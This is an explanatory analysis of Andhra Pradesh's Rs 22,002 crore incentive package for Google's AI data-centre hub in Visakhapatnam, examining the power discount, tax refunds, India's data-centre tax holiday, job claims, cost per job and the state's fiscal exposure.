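The items with known caps add up to Rs 10,919 crore, about half the package. Land, stamp duty and water add perhaps another Rs 100 crore. Unless the order contains some other large item, the remaining Rs 11,000 crore or so must be for the waived electricity duty, transmission charges and surcharge. With the power discount included, electricity would then make up more than 70% of the package.

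### Cash paid and revenue forgone

The state pays the capital subsidy directly, and someone has to pay the supplier the rupee taken off the power price. At their caps, the two subsidies total Rs 6,929 crore, which the state would have to take from its budget or recover from other electricity customers.

The SGST refunds return tax the project has already paid, so the state gives up revenue but does not pay out more than it collected. The order covers "net" SGST, which is the tax that reaches the state after businesses deduct credits for tax on their own purchases.

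Waiving stamp duty and electricity duty costs the state revenue only if Google would have built the project there anyway. Other customers or taxpayers, however, have to cover the waived transmission charges.

The hub's electricity licence makes the value of the power incentives harder to estimate. It lets Raiden bypass the local distributors, which could otherwise have taken Re 1 per unit off its bill. The state could still pay Raiden the discount, but neither side has explained how this would work. Raiden may also no longer owe the surcharge that the state agreed to waive.

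### How long the power discount lasts

The discount could run for 15 years on paper, but a full gigawatt would use up the money much sooner:

8.76 billion units × Re 1 = Rs 876 crore a year

Rs 4,800 crore ÷ Rs 876 crore = about 5.5 years

The hub will start below full load. If 400 megawatts ran from January 2029 and the other 600 from August 2031, in line with the companies' schedules, the discount would run out early in 2036, seven years after opening. At 75% of full power, it would last almost nine years.

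Only the last five years of the discount depend on the hub's investment and capacity, and a successful hub would have used up the Rs 4,800 crore before year ten. Money would be left only if the site averaged less than about 550 megawatts over the decade, and a hub that small might well have missed its capacity target. The condition therefore gives Google almost no extra reason to finish the project.

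### What Google has to do for the money

PTI's account of the order mentions no milestones for the other incentives. The Week reported that officials described the operating incentives more generally as "milestone-based" and spread over a decade. The reported conditions include no hiring target.

Most of the other incentives depend on actual spending, which protects the state if Google builds nothing, but less so if it builds only part of the hub. The construction-tax refund reaches its cap at about Rs 25,000 crore of building work, and at Adani's prices the first 400 megawatts alone will cost Rs 28,000 crore to Rs 30,000 crore. The capital subsidy reaches its cap at Rs 21,290 crore (about $2.4 billion) of machinery. If AI servers count as machinery, the first phase could easily reach that cap too.

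Google could therefore collect both incentives in full for less than half of the planned gigawatt. That limits the state's bill for the later phases, but the strongest incentives come early. The state would have done better to hold back part of the capital subsidy until the whole gigawatt was running.

The companies have probably already received some of the land and stamp-duty benefits, since Adani's site companies registered two of the three sites in September 2026. A December 2025 order extended the incentives to Raiden's notified partners, as Muttevi (2025) reports in *Vizag*. The power discount can't start until a data centre opens.

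### The national tax holiday

The central government's incentive addresses a tax risk that worried cloud companies. A foreign company normally pays Indian tax on its business profits only if it has a "permanent establishment" in the country, such as an office or other fixed place of business. If servers in India counted as one, India might try to tax part of the profit on services that computers in Visakhapatnam provided to customers in Japan or Germany.

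Indian rulings gave foreign companies reason to worry that equipment in India could count as a permanent establishment, or taxable presence. *Rewiring digital nexus* (Vasudevan, Bharadwaj and Manaktala, 2026) describes two of the rulings. In 2007 a Delhi tax tribunal decided that the travel-booking company Galileo had a permanent establishment because it supplied and controlled computer terminals in Indian travel agencies. In 2018 the Authority for Advance Rulings reached a similar conclusion about MasterCard's processing equipment at its customers' premises. An Indian subsidiary owned the machines, but the authority gave more weight to control and use than to ownership.

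The Finance Act of 2026 gives foreign companies a tax exemption until 31 March 2047 on income they earn by using data-centre services in India. PIB's *Budget 2026–27 Sets the Stage for India as a Global Hub* (2026), a government explainer, describes the exemption as a way to give long-term certainty to projects that need a lot of money up front. Parliament relaxed the conditions in August. According to Rao's *India’s Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Act 2026*, the president assented on 17 August, and the changes generally apply from 1 April.

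TaxGuru's *FAQs — The Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026* sets out the original conditions and the changes. The main requirements are now:

- An Indian company must operate the data centre, which it may own or lease.
- The foreign company must not own or operate any of the centre's physical infrastructure or resources.
- It must sell to users in India through an Indian reseller.
- It must file information with the tax authorities, and the data centre must meet any further conditions the government sets.

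The original law also required the government to approve each foreign company and each data centre by name. The amendment dropped both requirements, according to *Summary Taxation Bill 2026* by PRS Legislative Research, an independent research group.

India still taxes the Indian companies that run the data centres. If such a company belongs to the same group as the foreign company it serves, the tax authorities will accept a price of cost plus 15% without detailed checks. For example, a subsidiary that spent Rs 1,000 crore running a data centre could charge its parent Rs 1,150 crore. At a 25% rate, it would owe about Rs 38 crore in tax on its Rs 150 crore profit. The parent's profit from selling the computing power abroad would be exempt.

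### Does the tax holiday cover Google?

Google can probably use the exemption for cloud computing if it arranges the project carefully. Raiden is an Indian company, and the August change lets it operate a data centre leased from AdaniConneX. Previously, the Indian operator also had to own the data centre, which would have been awkward for a project on Adani's land.

The chips are a bigger difficulty because Google will supply them, but the foreign company claiming the exemption cannot own any of the centre's infrastructure or resources. Vasudevan and colleagues warn of complications if that company owns some of the equipment. The obvious solution is for Raiden or another Indian subsidiary to own the chips and charge the foreign company for their use, but Google has not said whether it will do this.

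It is also unclear how much of Google's income qualifies. Finance ministry sources said the exemption is for a company that "provides cloud services globally including in India", according to DT Next's *Foreign firms to meet 4 essential conditions to qualify for tax holiday*. That description fits Google Cloud, but Search and YouTube earn most of their money from advertising. Vasudevan and colleagues doubt that the exemption covers all the income of a business that uses data centres only in the background. Much of the hub's computing power will probably go to products like these.

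Even for cloud services, experts disagree about whether the tax exemption covers sales in India. Vasudevan and colleagues argue that it could cover what the foreign company earns through its Indian reseller. Bloomberg Government's *India Budget Paved Way for Tech Investment with Tax Certainty* describes it as covering income from overseas customers. The reseller pays tax in either case.

Google seems to have asked for changes of this kind. In Lokmat Times' *Google will change Vizag’s landscape like Microsoft transformed Hyderabad*, the state's IT minister, Nara Lokesh, recalls that the company wanted amendments to state and central laws. Chief minister N. Chandrababu Naidu took the matter to the finance minister and the prime minister. CIO Insider also quotes a statement that the authorities had "clarified the definition of 'permanent establishment'" to give tax certainty. The exemption is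 also open to Google's competitors, so it is not a subsidy for Visakhapatnam alone. It adds to the state's Rs 22,002 crore, and its value to Google is unknown.

### The job figures

The state's order promises "thousands of direct and indirect jobs". That could mean 2,000 or 50,000, and it combines jobs at the data centres with jobs that depend on them indirectly.

In an October 2026 AFP interview carried by Gulf News, Google's Alexander Smith said an average Google data-centre development employs about 4,200 construction workers a year for three to five years. Once open, he said, each facility has "hundreds of specialist on-site roles" and should operate for at least 20 years. Google also says it supports nine jobs in the surrounding community for every job inside a data centre, and that such a development generates about $688 million a year in local economic activity.

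The construction figure is plausible and may be low, because most of Google's data centres are in richer countries, where builders use more machinery and fewer people. However, it describes an average site and is not a forecast for Visakhapatnam. Over three to five years, it amounts to 12,600 to 21,000 years of work, counting each worker once for every year on the project.

The claim of nine outside jobs is much less certain. Such ratios usually come from models that follow a company's spending through its suppliers and the shops where workers spend their wages. The models often assume the workers would otherwise have had no job. A data centre tends to get a high ratio because it spends heavily and employs few people. Google did not tell AFP which model it used or how far the "surrounding community" extends.

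Google gave no method for the $688 million either. Electricity alone could account for most of it. At an assumed Rs 6 per unit, a gigawatt running all year would cost Rs 5,256 crore, or about $580 million, much of which could go to power plants far from the city. If Google's figure measures total spending, it is a poor measure of local incomes. Divided among 500 permanent jobs and nine outside jobs for each, the $688 million comes to nearly $138,000 per job, many times what most people in Visakhapatnam earn.

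As a rough comparison, the state expects up to 1,000 jobs from another data centre in Visakhapatnam district, a Rs 31,387 crore project at Amanam, according to Business Standard's *Andhra approves ₹31,387-crore green AI data centre project in Visakhapatnam* (2026). At the same ratio of jobs to investment, Google's hub would provide about 2,800. That is probably too high for permanent staff, since the 1,000 is a maximum and may include other workers.

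Access Partnership's forecast is for American GDP, so it does not show what India would gain in return for its subsidies. Google Cloud's *Google Announces First AI Hub in India, Bringing Company’s Full AI Stack* (2025) attributes the gain to cloud and AI adoption and to American staff and resources, and gives no equivalent figure for India. The first phase should open about two years before the forecast period ends in 2030, so much of the gain would have to come from designing and equipping the hub, or from very rapid adoption.

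### What each job costs

The cost per job depends mainly on how many permanent jobs "hundreds" means, and whether that number is for each campus or the whole hub. The table shows the cost per job if the state pays the full Rs 22,002 crore, converted at 90 rupees to the dollar. The last row uses the ratio from the Amanam project.

| Permanent posts | Package per post | Package per job, with nine outside jobs for each post |
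|---|---|---|
| 300 | Rs 73 crore ($8.1 million) | Rs 7.3 crore |
| 500 | Rs 44 crore ($4.9 million) | Rs 4.4 crore |
| 1,000 | Rs 22 crore ($2.4 million) | Rs 2.2 crore |
| 2,800 | Rs 7.9 crore ($0.9 million) | Rs 0.8 crore |

These figures overstate the cost to the state because they include taxes it would not have collected without the project. The capital subsidy and the power discount alone would come to about Rs 14 crore per job for 500 jobs.

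The jobs should also last a long time. If the hub employed 500 people for 20 years, the full package would come to Rs 2.2 crore per job per year. Counting the nine outside jobs that Google claims for each job at the hub, the figure would be Rs 22 lakh. That is still more than most Indian engineers earn, so the state could employ the same people directly for less.

Construction would provide 16,800 years of work (4,200 workers a year for four years), compared with 10,000 from the permanent posts (500 staff for two decades). Much of the hub's direct benefit to local workers may therefore come before the data centres are finished, and that benefit will depend on whether the builders hire locally.

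### Training and community programmes

Google has announced several programmes for people near the hub. Its post on the groundbreaking gives numbers for four of them:

- The Skills Trade and Readiness (STAR) programme will train more than 1,000 local workers.
- A partnership with the ICT Academy will train more than 1,200 students and educators. Between them, the two schemes cover subjects from construction and facility operations to generative AI.
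- The NARI Shakti programme, with the Learning Links Foundation, will help more than 10,000 women on low incomes turn work they do at home into small businesses.
- A programme with the Sambhav Foundation will give more than 1,000 people in fishing communities navigation and weather-forecasting tools, and teach them to process their catch and keep it cold.

Google will also give grants to schools and social enterprises through the Google Udaan India Fund. On 1 December 2026, the company and the state added plans for small businesses, education and healthcare, The New Indian Express reported.

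The four programmes should reach about 13,200 people, three-quarters of them women starting small businesses. Supporting these businesses may do more for poor families than a few technical jobs would, but it is unrelated to running a data centre. STAR is the programme most likely to lead to work at the hub. Its 1,000 places are few compared with the thousands of builders the project needs, but they could cover a good part of the permanent staff.

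The figures are targets for how many people take part. Google has not published a budget for the programmes or said how many trainees it expects to find work. Its promise to consider local suppliers first could matter more than the training if small firms win a substantial share of the work. A yearly count of local hires and contracts would show whether they do.

### Can the state afford it?

Priyank Kharge, the IT minister of neighbouring Karnataka, asked whether Andhra Pradesh or any other state could afford such discounts on land, water, electricity and taxes, according to The News Minute's *Inside the subsidies for Google’s Vizag data centre amid Andhra-Karnataka spar*. The question is a good one, although Kharge is not a neutral judge, because Karnataka's capital, Bengaluru, competes with Andhra Pradesh for technology companies.

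For this project alone, the answer is probably yes. Spread over 15 years, the package averages about Rs 1,470 crore a year, around 0.5% of a state budget of a little over Rs 3 lakh crore. The worry is what happens if every data centre gets similar treatment. The same terms for all 6.5 gigawatts that the state has allocated would cost:

6.5 × Rs 22,002 crore = about Rs 1.43 lakh crore

That is nearly half of a year's budget. The state may offer later companies less, since the first large investor usually has the most bargaining power.

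The New Indian Express' *'Struggling with water scarcity'* (2026) describes residents' objections, which are mostly about water, electricity and the environment. Opponents also argue that data centres rarely benefit the people who live beside them. The Communist Party of India (Marxist), part of the state opposition, has protested over the detentions at Tarluvada. The project also causes losses for the farmers there, which are not counted in the package.

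Lokesh replies that bad experiences in the United States do not apply to India, which has a single national grid. The News Minute reports that the minister also offered to listen to young opponents while the state's police were trying to censor social media posts critical of the projects.

### Will the taxes pay for it?

According to The Week, the state designed the incentives to support fast growth while "safeguarding state revenue". The best evidence that they protect revenue is the tax on construction. At Adani's price, a full gigawatt would involve Rs 70,000 crore to Rs 75,000 crore of building work. If all that work carried SGST at 9%, the state would collect Rs 6,300 crore to Rs 6,750 crore and refund at most Rs 2,245 crore, leaving it more than Rs 4,000 crore. That would cover well over half of the capital subsidy and power discount.

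In a less favourable case, using the lower construction cost reported for Adavivaram of about Rs 35 crore per megawatt, the state would keep only about Rs 900 crore. Tax credits could reduce both this estimate and the higher one. The state's registration rule for builders and suppliers should at least protect this income.

Andhra Pradesh will collect less tax from the hub's sales than the hub's size suggests. India's goods and services tax generally goes to the state where the customer is, so if a company in Bengaluru rents computing power from Visakhapatnam, the state share goes to Karnataka. Exports carry no such tax. Tax on company profits goes to the central government, which passes 41% of its shared taxes to the states. Andhra Pradesh, which bears most of the subsidy, gets about 4% of the states' portion, or less than Rs 2 crore from every Rs 100 crore of tax.

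### Investment that follows Google

The state's other argument is that Google will attract more companies. Lokesh told the state assembly in August 2026 that Google's decision had made other IT firms more interested in Visakhapatnam, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Misinformation Being Spread On Vizag Data Centres* (2026). He has also predicted that Google will change the city as Microsoft changed Hyderabad.

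The comparison between Visakhapatnam and Hyderabad is weak. Microsoft opened a development centre in Hyderabad that hired large numbers of engineers, who could later start companies or move to other employers. A data centre needs far fewer workers, such as technicians, electricians and guards. The comparison would be stronger if Google also opened a large engineering office in Visakhapatnam.

Some new investment is clearly linked to the hub, such as EcoBox's logistics park and the rack-assembly plant. Reliance's planned Rs 1.08 lakh crore data centre in neighbouring Vizianagaram is much larger, but its connection to Google is less certain, because Reliance may have chosen the area for the coast and the state's general policy.

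Reliance is also getting "tailor-made" incentives and a guaranteed water supply for 20 years, though it will pay for the water, according to Telecom Live's *Andhra Pradesh clears over 800 acres for Reliance’s ₹1 lakh-cr AI data*. If each new company needs its own subsidy, the state cannot count later projects as a free benefit of subsidising the first.

In November 2026, Chief Minister Naidu put the investment proposals Andhra Pradesh had attracted since June 2024 at Rs 32.49 lakh crore (about $360 billion), Aruna reported. Google's Rs 87,520 crore is less than 3% of that total. The total cannot measure Google's influence because it counts proposals rather than spending and starts 16 months before Google announced the hub.

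Lokesh has also said that Google compared several countries and Indian states and chose Andhra Pradesh for its "speed of doing business". If speed was the deciding factor, the state might have won the project with a smaller subsidy. But it had to make its offer without knowing what its rivals would pay, and Google had good reason to keep the bidders competing.
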